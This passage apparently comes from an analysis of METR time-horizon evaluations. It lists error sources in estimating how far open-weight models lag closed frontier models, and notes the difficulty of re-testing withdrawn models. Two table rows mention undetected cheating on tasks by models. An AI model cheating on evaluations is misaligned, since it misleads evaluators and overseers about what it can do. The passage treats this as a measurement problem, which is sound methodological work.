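| Every human time is wrong by the same factor | Yes | None |
| Human times are wrong mainly for long tasks | No, the closed frontier more | Distorts the doublings rule; usually leaves the matched-model lag alone |
| Tasks are cleaner than real work | Unknown | None if every model loses equally and growth rates match |
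| Faulty host or unsuitable scaffold | No, mostly open-weight models | Too long, by about one doubling time for each halved horizon |
| Undetected cheating by the open-weight model | No | Too short |
| Undetected cheating by the newest closed model | No | Too long by the doublings rule; usually no effect on the matched-model lag |
| Public solutions | No, newer models more | Too short in a matched comparison |
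| Closed frontier above 16 hours | No | Gap to the newest closed models is only a minimum |

The most direct way to reduce the errors that don't cancel is to test both models again, at the same time and with the same scaffold, budget and checks for cheating. This may not be possible, because a developer can withdraw a closed model, whereas an open-weight model remains available to anyone who kept a copy. When METR moved to TH1.1, it switched to Inspect, an evaluation framework from AISI, and could not re-test some older models because they were no longer publicly available. Comparisons with those models have to use METR's old results, which came from its earlier software and tasks.
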